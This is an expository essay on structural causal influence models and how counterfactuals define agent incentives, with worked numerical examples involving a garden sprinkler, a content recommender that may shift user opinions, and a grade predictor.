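# Structural causal influence models and the counterfactual meaning of incentives

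## Causal questions and decision problems: the background

A structural causal influence model is a mathematical description of a decision problem. It contains an agent's decision, one or more measures of how good the outcome is by the agent's standards, and any other relevant variables. Every variable except the decision has a rule that determines its value from its causes, and all randomness comes from separate background variables. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these models to define when an agent has an incentive to influence something or to react to it. These definitions rest on counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened in the same case had something been different. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the work to keeping AI systems under human control.

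The models join two older tools, causal graphs and influence diagrams. A garden sprinkler is enough to introduce both.

### A sprinkler and a lawn

Let S be 1 if the sprinkler is on during a given season and 0 if it is off, and let H be 1 if the grass is healthy at the end of that season. The sprinkler is on half the time. With the sprinkler on, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9; with it off, the probability is 0.1. Multiplying these numbers gives the joint distribution, the probability of every combination:

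| | Healthy grass (H = 1) | Unhealthy grass (H = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on (S = 1) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sprinkler off (S = 0) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A directed graph can hold the same information. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from S to H, which makes S a parent of H. The descendants of a node are all the nodes reachable from it by following arrows. In the graphs used here, no path of arrows leads back to its starting node. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. S has no parents, so its table is the single number 0.5. The table for H has one row for each setting of the sprinkler.

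Graph and tables together form a Bayesian network if multiplying the tables gives back the joint distribution:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. For the lawn this is just P(s, h) = P(s) · P(h | s). The network answers questions about what one observation reveals about another variable. If a passer-by notices healthy grass, how likely is it that the sprinkler is on? The healthy seasons have total probability 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, and the sprinkler is on in 0.45 of that, so P(S=1 | H=1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

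Reversing the arrow gives the network H → S. Let P(H=1) = 0.5, and let the sprinkler be on with probability 0.9 when the grass is healthy and 0.1 when it is not. Multiplying these probabilities gives exactly the same joint probability table as before. H → S is therefore as good a Bayesian network as S → H, even though it is absurd as a description of how a garden works.

The absurdity starts to matter once somebody intervenes. Suppose a gardener lays healthy turf, regardless of whether the sprinkler has been on. This intervention is written do(H=1), which means setting H to 1 from outside and leaving the other mechanisms as they are. We compute the result by deleting every arrow into H, replacing its table with the fixed value 1, and keeping the rest of the network. Laying turf does not change the sprinkler's table, which still gives a probability of 0.5, so P(S=1 | do(H=1)) = 0.5. Intervening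 on the sprinkler instead gives P(H=1 | do(S=1)) = 0.9, the same as the observed rate, because nothing else in this example affects both the sprinkler and the grass.

Apply the same recipe to H → S and the two answers come out as 0.9 and 0.5, both wrong. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in a series of posts called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, explain what has gone missing: with only the joint distribution in hand, there is no way to tell which factor the intervention should replace. A causal Bayesian network supplies the missing fact. It is a Bayesian network whose arrows point from cause to effect, so that the recipe gives the right distribution for every possible intervention on its variables. In general, for a set of variables X that someone fixes at x,

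P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product running over the variables outside X,

for every v that agrees with x, and zero for every other v. Which way the arrows point is something one has to learn from experiments or from knowing about sprinklers.

In the turf example, confusing observation with intervention gives 0.9 instead of 0.5. The same confusion can also reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary population in which about 74% of patients who take a certain drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if no one did. The doctors in the example prescribe mainly to patients with hypertension, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease ever have that symptom. The drug looks effective in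 the records because the people who take it are mostly people who were likely to live.

### Three levels of causal question

The sprinkler was on this season and the grass is healthy. Would the grass have been healthy if the sprinkler had been off? The probability that it would have been is P(H_{S=0} = 1 | S=1, H=1), where H_{S=0} is the value H would have taken in this same case with the sprinkler off.

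The answer need not be 0.1, the rate at which grass does well without the sprinkler, because that rate is an average over all seasons and the question concerns a particular season in which the grass did well with water. The soil that season may have been damp enough for the sprinkler to make no difference, or the grass may have done well only because of the sprinkler. The table lists seasons with the sprinkler on and seasons with it off in separate rows, and no entry pairs the two outcomes for one season. Several accounts of how grass responds to water therefore fit every number in the table but imply different answers.

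A better experiment would not help either, because switching the sprinkler on and off at random would only return the same rates, 0.9 and 0.1. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who worked out much of this theory, notes in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* that nobody can re-run a trial on patients who have already taken a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Unusual experimental designs can measure some counterfactual quantities, as Yang and Bareinboim describe in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, but they cannot answer a question that needs both outcomes of a single case.

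Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions by the information they demand. For the lawn it looks like this:

| Level | Question | Answer | Kind of model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | The grass is healthy. How likely is it that the sprinkler is on? | 0.9 | Bayesian network |
| Interventional | Someone lays healthy turf. How likely is it that the sprinkler is on? | 0.5 | Causal Bayesian network |
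| Counterfactual | The sprinkler was on and the grass is healthy. Would it have been healthy with the sprinkler off? | Not fixed by the table | Structural causal model |

A structural causal model replaces the probability tables with explicit mechanisms, so the values of the background variables determine everything else in the model. Each kind of model can also answer the questions at the levels below its own. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) offers a rough test for telling interventional and counterfactual questions apart: interventional questions typically look forward to what an action would do, and counterfactual ones look back at events that have already occurred. The test works for lawns and patients but less well for incentives, where one often wants to compare two hypothetical versions of the same case before anything has happened.

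Bareinboim and colleagues proved that facts at a lower level almost never determine all the facts at a higher one. If one drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability would be zero that its associational facts determined all its interventional ones, or that its interventional facts determined all its counterfactual ones. One exception is a model in which the grass is healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, with no chance involved. An experiment would then settle every counterfactual about the grass.

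However, the theorem concerns whole levels, and we can sometimes still answer a particular question from lower-level data plus an assumption. In the lawn example, the table and the arrow S → H were enough to compute the effect of turning on the sprinkler.

### Adding a decision

Influence diagrams, which decision analysts have used since the 1970s, add an agent to the graph. They have chance nodes (usually ovals) for ordinary variables, decision nodes (rectangles) for what the agent controls, and utility nodes (diamonds) for what the agent wants. Unlike the other arrows, those into a decision node show the only variables the agent observes before choosing.

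Every node has a probability table except the decision, which has none until the agent adopts a policy. A policy gives the probability of each option for every combination of observations, so it can be a fixed rule or involve randomness. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, and one can compute the expected utility, which is the average total of the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

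In Carey's version of the lawn, S becomes a decision and a new utility node U equals H, so the agent wants healthy grass. The agent observes nothing before deciding, so a policy is a single number p, the probability of turning the sprinkler on. Its expected utility is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, which is largest at p = 1. The only optimal policy is therefore to turn the sprinkler on, with expected utility 0.9.

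A decision problem often has more than one optimal policy. Hammond and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who sees whether it is raining before he decides whether to turn on his sprinkler, and whose grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. He has to water on dry days, but watering makes no difference on wet days, so "water only when dry" and "always water" are both optimal. Knowing that Mr Jones acts optimally therefore does not tell us whether he responds to the rain. For this reason, some of the most important incentive concepts refer to what all optimal policies have in common.

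Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, place influence diagrams between the associational and interventional levels of the causal hierarchy. Choosing a policy amounts to intervening on the decision, so the diagram describes the effects of the agent's choice. But the arrows among the other variables need only represent the probabilities correctly, as H → S did above. A causal influence diagram (CID) requires every arrow to represent causal influence. Once a policy is specified, a CID can therefore predict the effect of an intervention on any of its variables. It still cannot be used to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether this season's grass would have survived without water.

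Even without numbers, a graph can show that some variables carry no information about others, using a test called d-separation. A path between two nodes may run with or against the arrows. A set Z of variables whose values are already known blocks the path if Z contains the middle node of a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C on it. Z also blocks the path if the path has a collider A → B ← C and Z contains neither B nor any descendant of B. If Z blocks every path between the two nodes, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given Z in at least one such model. Carey's example is the diagram O → D → U, in which an agent observes O, makes decision D and receives utility U. O might be a coin toss that a gardener watches before setting the sprinkler. The only path from O to U is a chain through D, so D blocks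 it, and the coin carries no information about the utility once the decision is fixed. The gardener can therefore ignore the coin without losing any expected utility, whatever the probabilities are.

### A recommender and a grade predictor

Two larger examples from Everitt and colleagues will recur. Each has a single decision, and each raises a worry that a sprinkler does not.

A content recommender picks posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Its designers want it to find posts that suit the user's interests, not to make the user's clicks easier to predict by showing them polarising material. In the simplest version, the decision D is whether to show political or apolitical posts, O is the user's opinions after seeing them, and U is the number of clicks. The arrows are D → O, O → U and D → U. A fuller version adds a node for the user's initial opinions.

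Posts can therefore raise clicks in two ways. A user may click because the posts are interesting, or because earlier posts have changed what the user finds interesting. The designers want the first effect and object to the second, but clicks count the same either way. Separating the two effects requires considering how a user would respond to one set of posts while holding the opinions that a different set would have produced. A real user may never be in that position, so the example requires counterfactuals, and a larger experiment alone would not be enough.

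A university uses the grade predictor to estimate how well its applicants will do. The predictor's decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is the accuracy of that prediction. It receives each applicant's gender and high school. For this hypothetical group of students, Everitt and colleagues stipulate that race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the university grade. These effects form the chain race → high school → education → grade in the diagram. Gender has no effect on the grade. Arrows also run from gender and high school to the predicted grade, and from both the actual and the predicted grade to accuracy.

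The university wants accurate predictions that do not treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The predictor never receives an applicant's race, but it does receive their school, which race influences. The question is whether it would have predicted a different grade for the same applicant if the applicant's race had been different. Comparing average predictions across racial groups does not answer this, because the averages could be equal even if a change of race would raise the prediction for some applicants and lower it for others.

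## How influence diagrams acquired explicit mechanisms

For decades decision analysts drew influence diagrams while avoiding the word "cause". They wanted to find the best option, and for that they only needed to know what each policy would lead to. Carey explains that the only causal information in an ordinary diagram is the link between a decision and its descendants.

An influence diagram can omit even the effects of the decision. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) gives the example of a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet to whether the bettor wins, because the probability of winning is 1/2 either way. Yet on every toss, the other bet would have changed whether the bettor won.

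An ordinary diagram can also need an arrow where there is no direct effect. In an example from Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, and the patient decides whether to take it and then may or may not recover. Suppose the recommendation can affect recovery only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment, but a gene missing from the diagram influences how patients respond to both advice and treatment. Patients who took the treatment against advice may then differ genetically from those who took it on advice. The recommendation therefore helps to predict recovery even among patients who took the treatment, so the diagram needs an arrow from recommendation to recovery.

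### Cause defined through decisions

Heckerman and Shachter asked what people use the notion of causality for, rather than what causality is. They built their answer on the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an act and a state of the world together determine the consequence. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be bad. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is bad, so the consequence of that act is uncertain only because the cook doesn't know the state of the egg.

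The cook could at least break the egg into a saucer first. With most decisions nobody can observe the state of the world. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, there are four possibilities:

| State of the world | If the smoker continues | If the smoker quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets cancer | Stays free of it |
| 2 | Stays free of it | Stays free of it |
| 3 | Gets cancer | Gets cancer |
| 4 | Stays free of it | Gets cancer |

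Each row is a response type, which lists how one case would respond to each option. The smoker will see the outcome in only one of the two columns.

Heckerman and Shachter call a variable unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it takes the same value whichever option the person chooses. They also need a weaker, conditional version. Write X[S, d] for the value of X in state S after act d. Then X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by Y if, for every possible state S and every two acts d₁ and d₂,

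Y[S, d₁] = Y[S, d₂] implies X[S, d₁] = X[S, d₂].

X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by Y if the decision cannot change X without also changing Y. A set of variables C is a set of causes of X, with respect to the decision, if X is unresponsive in states limited by C but not in states limited by any smaller part of C. In the medical example, recovery can differ between the two recommendations only if whether the patient takes the treatment also differs. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation.

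Whether something counts as a cause depends on the decisions being considered. The patient's genotype causes nothing with respect to the recommendation, since no advice can alter it. If we add a decision about gene therapy, even an imaginary one, genotype can become a cause. Heckerman and Shachter count this dependence as an advantage, because a decision maker need not work out what causes every correlation they cannot change. It also requires people to specify which intervention they mean. Someone might believe that gender causes breast cancer with respect to changing chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to surgery at birth.

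Heckerman and Shachter use the same approach to define intervention, which Pearl had taken as a starting point. In their definition, a decision intervenes directly on a variable only if it affects that variable and can change other things only by changing it. Suppose we test whether wealth makes a certain person happy by giving them a large sum of money and telling them it is stolen. For most people this would be a poor test, because knowing about the theft affects happiness directly. But we can recognize that flaw only if we already know something about what causes happiness.

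In their framework, nothing can cause a decision, because the decision maker controls it. This rule is sensible for advising the decision maker, but it becomes a serious obstacle later, when the aim is to predict what an agent will do, because the decision itself must then be explained.

The 1994 paper turns the definition into a condition on graphs, which requires that the decisions make no further difference to a variable once the values of its parents are fixed. The diagram of the coin bet does not meet this condition until it has an arrow from the bet to winning. Heckerman and Shachter called a diagram that meets the condition a "causal influence diagram", but their condition is weaker than the one for a CID, in which every arrow between variables must be causal.

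### Howard canonical form

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, had a practical reason for wanting explicit mechanisms. Analysts often calculate the value of information, which is how much a decision maker would gain by observing a variable before choosing. This calculation makes no sense for lung cancer in the smoking example. Whether the smoker gets cancer depends on whether they smoke, so they cannot observe it before deciding.

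The smoker could, however, learn something about which row of the table they are in. Howard canonical form adds the row to the diagram as a variable, which Heckerman and Shachter call a mapping variable. Cancer then becomes a deterministic function of the decision and the row. All the uncertainty is now in the row, which the decision does not affect. A laboratory test of how susceptible the smoker's lung tissue is to smoke would provide partial information about the row, and could be worth at most the value of knowing the row outright.

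The analyst has to supply more probabilities in return. An ordinary diagram needs two numbers, the cancer rates with and without smoking, while a distribution over four rows needs three. In general, if a variable has *c* possible values and its causes have *a* possible settings, the distribution can have up to *cᵃ* rows.

Heckerman and Shachter generalised Howard's form. Their canonical form requires every variable that responds to a decision to be a descendant of one, and every descendant of a decision to be a deterministic function of its parents. Howard's rows list only responses to decisions, but theirs can also list responses to other variables, so that recovery can be a function of taking the treatment. Some patients, however, refuse the treatment whatever the doctor recommends. Neither recommendation shows whether the treatment would have cured them, so their row is not well defined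 until we imagine another way of giving it to them. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a shorter paper from 1995, they suggest injecting the drug without the patient's knowledge. Physically forcing the patient to take it might be unsuitable, since the force itself could make the patient worse.

With the rows in place, one can use the diagram to answer counterfactual questions about the consequences of a decision. For example, if a person has not smoked, has eaten well, and has neither lung cancer nor heart trouble, how likely is it that they would have had lung cancer if they had smoked and eaten badly? Heckerman and Shachter make two copies of every variable that the decisions can affect, and keep one shared copy of everything else, including genotype and the mapping variables. They enter the facts in one copy and the alternative decisions in the other, and apply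 the ordinary rules of probability. The facts are informative about the alternative because both copies share the same rows. In the simple smoking table, for instance, a non-smoker without cancer cannot be in row 3 or row 4.

But this works only downstream of the decision. Genotype appears once, with a probability table and no mechanism, so the model cannot represent how other upstream variables would have changed if genotype had been different. The decision has no mechanism either, so canonical form cannot represent whether a person would have smoked if their genes had been different.

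Canonical form is still close to Pearl's structural causal models. Heckerman and Shachter proved that if the decision maker can intervene separately on every variable, and has no other decisions, the diagram becomes a set of structural equations in which the mapping variables serve as Pearl's background variables. Pearl requires these variables to be mutually independent, but canonical form lets them depend on, say, a shared gene. Allowing this dependence reduces the number of probabilities in one version of the medical example from 31 to 13. Requiring independence, however, ensures that d-separation on the graph remains a valid test of which variables are independent.

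Shachter and Heckerman returned to the subject in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010). The value of control is how much a decision maker would gain from being able to set a variable they do not currently set. Carey illustrates this with a game that pays 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden fair coin has landed. The best guess earns 0.5 on average, and a player who could set the coin would earn 1, so control of the coin is worth 0.5. Calculating this value requires knowing what would happen if the variable were set, which is what an intervention describes.

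### Dawid's functions and doubts

The statistician Philip Dawid described a functional influence diagram in a 2002 article, *Influence Diagrams for Causal Modelling and Inference*. The diagram replaces conditional probability tables with functions both upstream and downstream of the decision, whereas Howard's form does so only downstream. Everitt and colleagues credit Dawid with the original idea for their model, though they regard his 2002 version as an informal precursor.

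This inheritance is odd because Dawid has long argued against relying on deterministic functions. Dawid (2014) prefers to reason about decisions using probabilities alone, which needs only a small extension of standard statistics, and finds this simpler both mathematically and philosophically. A more serious worry is that the choice of functions can affect the answer to a counterfactual question, as it did in the lawn example. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) acknowledges this problem. Dawid is right that the functions add nothing if the aim is only to choose the best treatment, so they are worth including only if we care about a question that cannot be asked without them.

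### Two pairs of models that no policy can separate

The case for making every arrow causal comes before the case for functions. Everitt and colleagues argue for causal arrows with two pairs of diagrams. The diagrams in each pair both satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's conditions and predict the same distribution whatever the agent does.

In one pair, a variable W copies the decision, so W = D. The agent's utility is either U = W + D or U = 2D. If U = W + D, the graph has arrows to U from both W and D; if U = 2D, it has only the arrow from D. To put numbers on this, let D be 0 or 1, and let W have a further possible value, 2, that no decision produces. Under every policy W equals D and the utility equals 2D, so the joint distributions are identical. An agent that chooses D = 1 with probability p expects a utility of 2p in either case, and the only optimal policy is to choose 1 every time. Yet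 the two models differ as soon as W and D come apart:

| | U = W + D | U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Utility when the agent chooses D = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility when D = 1 but W has the value it would have had under D = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Highest utility if the agent could also set W | 3 | 2 |

With U = W + D, part of the decision's effect on utility passes through W, so there is an instrumental control incentive on W. With U = 2D there is none. The value of control differs too. It is 1 in the left column and 0 in the right. (This depends on the extra value. If W could only be 0 or 1, control of it would be worth nothing in either model, because choosing D = 1 already sets W to 1.)

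Heckerman and Shachter's conditions cannot distinguish these models because they cover only changes that the decision can produce. D never changes U without changing W, so by their definition W is a cause of U with respect to D even when U = 2D. An additional decision that sets W independently of D would distinguish the models. Everitt and colleagues accept that adding such a decision for every variable would make the diagram fully causal.

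The other pair concerns what happens before the decision. In the first diagram, Y is a fair coin toss and W is a display that copies it. The agent sees W and guesses its value, earning 2 for correctly guessing 1, 1 for correctly guessing 0, and nothing for a wrong guess. The arrows are Y → W, W → D, W → U and D → U. The second diagram reverses the arrow between Y and W, so that W is the fair coin and Y copies it. Any given policy produces the same joint distribution in both diagrams, because Y and W are always equal and each value comes up half the time. The only optimal policy in either diagram is to guess W, which earns 1.5 on average.

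When the arrow is Y → W, changing Y changes the display and therefore the guess under every optimal policy, so Y has a response incentive. Control of Y is worth 0.5, because an agent that could fix Y at 1 would earn 2 every time. When the arrow is W → Y, changing Y alters nothing else, so there is no response incentive and control is worth nothing. Heckerman and Shachter's conditions allow either direction, since the guess affects neither Y nor W.

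These examples are a good argument for using causal arrows throughout the diagram, but not yet for replacing probability tables with functions. In both pairs, an experiment that set W or Y directly would show which model was right, and a CID with the correct arrows would represent the difference.

### A function for everything except the decision

The 2019 paper defined incentives by how much an agent would gain if it could observe or control a given variable. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that this definition includes things the agent has no means of doing. A chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to bring that about, and a pilot would have an incentive to observe the altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

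Carey and colleagues look for the incentives that shape a decision by asking which variables the agent can influence to its benefit and which variables influence what it does. They frame both questions in terms of individual cases. A policy responds to a variable if, in at least one case, changing that variable while holding all the background variables fixed would have changed the decision. A probability table does not specify what would have happened in the same case had a variable been different, and Howard's form specifies this only for the consequences of the decision.

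Carey and colleagues therefore introduced the structural causal influence model (SCIM), which has functions for variables both upstream and downstream of the decision, but not for the decision itself. They describe it as Dawid's functional model with utility nodes added. Adopting a policy supplies the missing function and makes the decision an ordinary variable with its own causes. This removes the obstacle in Heckerman and Shachter's framework. The agent can choose any policy, but once it has one, we can ask how its decision would have changed if its observations or their causes had been different.

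The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues kept this model and refined the incentive concepts. The 2020 paper's control incentive became the instrumental control incentive. The 2021 paper also brought back the value of information and the value of control, which answer different questions from the new definitions. The comparison examples come from the 2021 paper's appendix.

### Why not use a game tree?

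Game theorists usually represent decisions with a tree, in which each branch is a possible sequence of moves and chance events. Different branches may contain different variables. For example, if a gardener first decides whether to keep the lawn or replace it with gravel, only the branch with the lawn has a variable for the health of the grass.

This is a natural way to describe the choice, but it can leave the effects of interventions undefined. Carey notes that if the gardener might have chosen gravel, there is no defined probability that the grass is healthy if someone turns on the sprinkler, because part of the tree has no grass. A SCIM avoids the problem by giving every variable a value in every case. The modeller could add "no grass" as a third value for the health of the lawn, but would then have to decide what it means to set that variable to "healthy" in a gravel garden.

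We can also modify game trees so that causal questions always have answers. But a graph with one node per variable is more compact than a tree, which makes decision problems easier to solve and lets us rule out some incentives from the arrows alone.

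## The structural causal influence model and how it answers a counterfactual

Everitt and colleagues define a SCIM as a graph, a set of background variables, a set of functions and a probability distribution. We can see what each part does by adding numbers to the simplest version of the content recommender.

The graph is the recommender's CID, with the arrows D → O, D → U and O → U. Let D be 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, and let O be 1 if the user's opinions have shifted after reading the posts and 0 otherwise. U is still the number of clicks. Every variable has finitely many possible values, and a utility variable must be numeric and have no children.

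Each variable in the graph has its own background variable, which represents whatever affects it from outside the graph. The background variable for opinions is E. Political posts shift the opinions of impressionable users (E = 1) but not those of other users (E = 0). Clicks also have a background variable, but we can ignore it because nothing outside the graph affects clicks in this example. The decision's background variable, E_D, lets the agent randomise its decision.

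Every variable except the decision also has a function, which takes the values of its parents and its background variable and returns a single value:

O = D × E

U = D + 2O

Political posts therefore get one click on their own, and a shifted opinion adds two more. Apolitical posts get none, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.

Finally, the distribution gives the probability of each background value. Here E is 1 with probability 0.4. The background variables must be independent of one another, so how the agent's private coin landed gives no information about whether the user is impressionable.

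### Supplying the missing function

A policy supplies D's missing function, which takes the observed variables and E_D and returns a decision. This recommender observes nothing, so its policy can depend only on E_D. Suppose E_D is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The policy "show political posts if E_D is at most 7" then shows them with probability 0.7, while "always show political posts" ignores E_D.

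With a policy in place, the SCIM is an ordinary SCM, and the background values determine the value of every other variable. We write ε for a complete list of background values, which represents one particular user on one particular occasion. Starting from ε, we apply the functions in the order of the arrows to get D(ε), O(ε) and U(ε). The probability of any event is the total probability of the lists ε for which it happens.

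If the recommender shows political posts with probability p, its expected utility is p × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.8p. The only optimal policy is to show them every time, for an expected 1.8 clicks.

With ten equally likely values of E_D, the agent can choose an action with probability 0.7 but not 1/3. Carey notes that a continuous E_D would allow every probability but require some measure theory. Limiting the available probabilities never lowers the best attainable utility, because randomizing yields an average of the options' expected utilities, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

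### Changing a function

In an SCM, do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including the distribution of the background variables. For example, do(D = 0) cuts the link from E_D to the decision but does not change which users are impressionable. The potential response O_{D=0}(ε) is the opinion that the user described by ε would have after this intervention.

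A soft intervention replaces a function with another function of the same inputs, rather than with a constant. Changing the recommender from "always political" to a coin toss is a soft intervention on D.

Functions also let us use the same ε in several versions of the model and compare the results, which the probability tables of a CID do not.

### What would have happened to this user?

Suppose the recommender tosses a fair coin during a trial period to decide which posts to show, and we see that a user's opinions have shifted. We want to know how many times this user would have clicked if the posts had been apolitical. The calculation has three steps.

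1. Update the background variables. O = D × E is 1 only if D and E are both 1, so this user must be impressionable. The probability that E = 1 rises from 0.4 to 1.
2. Change the function. Replace the coin toss with D = 0.
3. Recompute. With D = 0 and E = 1, the functions give O = 0 and U = 0.

The user clicked three times but would not have clicked at all without political posts. Political posts therefore added three clicks for this user, compared with an average of 1.8 over all users.

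The evidence often leaves more doubt than this. Suppose we learn only that a user's opinions did not shift, and not which posts the user saw. Before we had this evidence, there were four possibilities:

| Posts shown | User | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | Not impressionable | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Apolitical | Impressionable | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Political | Not impressionable | 0.3 | 0.375 |
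| Political | Impressionable | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row is now impossible, and dividing the other probabilities by their total of 0.8 gives the final column. If this user had seen political posts, their opinions would have shifted with probability 0.25, and the expected clicks would have been 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. For a user we know nothing about, the probability of a shift is 0.4.

The update has also made the initially independent background variables dependent. If the coin chose political posts, the user cannot be impressionable. This dependence matters when we ask what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Only the user in the second row would then have shifted, so the probability of a shift is 0.25. Someone who updated E and E_D separately and multiplied the results would wrongly get 0.625 × 0.25, or about 0.16.

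We can also do the whole calculation as one sum. In Carey's notation, the probability that W would have been w under the intervention V = v, and that Y was in fact y, is

P(W_{V=v} = w, Y = y) = Σ P(ε), over every ε with W_{V=v}(ε) = w and Y(ε) = y.

Dividing by P(Y = y) then gives the probability of the counterfactual given the evidence. The three steps organise this sum so that we don't have to list every ε.

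### Opinions from one world, posts from another

Setting D = 0 removes both the political posts and their effect on opinions, so it does not show how many clicks the recommender gets by changing people's opinions. Separating the two requires keeping the political posts while giving users the opinions they would have had if they had seen apolitical posts.

A nested counterfactual describes this combination. We first find o = O_{D=0}(ε), the opinion this user would have had after apolitical posts. We then go back to the original model, set O to that value, and compute the clicks. Everitt and colleagues write the result as U with O_d as its subscript, where d is the alternative post. Under the optimal policy, the two kinds of user fare as follows:

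| | Not impressionable (60%) | Impressionable (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks with political posts, U | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Clicks with apolitical posts, U_{D=0} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion after apolitical posts, O_{D=0} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks with political posts but the opinion from the row above | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Expected utility falls from 1.8 to 1, so 0.8 of the recommender's 1.8 expected clicks depend on its effect on opinions. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses this kind of difference.

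Setting O = 0 for everyone gives the same answer in this example only because apolitical posts never change anyone's opinion. Suppose that 10% of users change their minds whatever they read, 40% do so only after political posts, and 50% never do. With political posts, the expected number of clicks is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. If each user kept the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, it would be 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. Setting O to 0 for everyone gives 1, and setting it to 1 gives 3. Neither intervention gives the nested answer of 1.2, because the opinion we need differs from user to user.

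A twin graph shows both versions of the case in one diagram. Alongside D, O and U, it has a node d for the alternative posts, a node for the opinion they would produce, and a node for the clicks that would follow. The background variable E has arrows to both opinion nodes because the user is the same in both versions. The alternative opinion also has an arrow from d. The alternative clicks have arrows from the alternative opinion and from the original D, because the user still sees the posts the recommender actually chose.

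Heckerman and Shachter also used two copies joined by shared variables, but only for the consequences of a decision. In an SCM we can copy any variable, including those upstream of the decision. The twin graph is a Bayesian network, so we can enter the evidence in one copy and compute the counterfactual in the other with the standard rules of probability.

### What the definition assumes

The assumption that background variables are independent is stronger than it may seem. Suppose opinions have no effect on clicks, but impressionable users click more on political posts. The clicks are then U = D + 2DE, while O = D × E as before. Users whose opinions shift still click three times, and other users who see political posts still click once. The joint distribution of posts, opinions and clicks is therefore the same as in the original model under any policy the recommender adopts.

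In the new model, however, if users kept the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them, expected clicks would stay at 1.8 instead of dropping to 1. This model is not a SCIM on the original graph, because E affects both O and U from outside the graph. To fix this, the modeller has to make impressionability a node, with arrows to opinions and to clicks. In general, anything that influences two variables must be in the graph. An experimenter who could set opinions directly would find out which model was right, but no one could tell from the recommender's own records.

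Finite domains are mostly a convenience, but they also guarantee that an optimal policy exists, since there are only finitely many policies to compare. If an agent could choose any number below 1 and its utility were that number, there would always be a better choice. No policy would be optimal, so any statement about "every optimal policy" would be vacuously true.

The graph can't contain cycles, so a feedback loop has to be spread out over time. If posts change opinions and opinions change which posts the recommender shows next, today's opinions and tomorrow's have to be separate nodes. The set of nodes also has to be the same in every case. *Position* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) gives the example of a casino game in which a player rolls a die and then draws that many cards. With an ordinary die, we can include six card nodes and add "not drawn" to their possible values. If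 the die had no highest number, we would need infinitely many nodes, although it would still make sense to ask whether the player would have won if they had rolled a six.

### Starting from the graph or from the functions

Everitt and colleagues begin with the graph and then choose functions that fit it. Each function may use only the variable's parents in the graph, but it need not use all of them. In the earlier example where W copies the decision, the utility U = 2D would still fit a graph with an arrow from W to U, even though the function doesn't use W. An arrow therefore means only that direct influence is possible, while a missing arrow rules it out.

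In his 2024 thesis, Carey instead derives the graph from the model. He starts with a complete SCM, removes the functions of the variables that are to be decisions, marks some of the other variables as utilities, and lists what each decision can observe. He then draws an arrow into each non-decision variable from every variable that its function depends on, and an arrow into each decision from everything it can observe. If we read "depends on" strictly, the idle arrow from W to U disappears.

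A later chapter of the same thesis has a slightly different version, with an arrow from every variable in a function's domain, even if the variable doesn't affect the function's value. This version also omits E_D and is limited to policies without randomness.

The choice hardly matters for a single model whose functions we know, because every counterfactual comes out the same either way. It matters more when we know only the graph, because we then want to reason about every model the graph permits, which the 2021 definition is designed to let us do. If we start from the functions instead, the graph summarises one model. Even then, the arrows into a decision show what the agent could use, so an observation keeps its arrow in the CID even if the agent's policy ignores it.

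### Variants with default behaviour, constraints and time

In a SCIM the decision has no mechanism until the agent provides one, so the agent cannot choose to leave it alone. Lee and Bareinboim, in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020), start from an SCM in which every variable already has a mechanism, including those the agent could control. They specify a mixed policy scope, which lists the variables the agent will set and what it will observe when setting each one. Any variable outside the list keeps its mechanism. Carey calls the result a scoped SCM and considers it nearly equivalent to a SCIM, apart from these default mechanisms.

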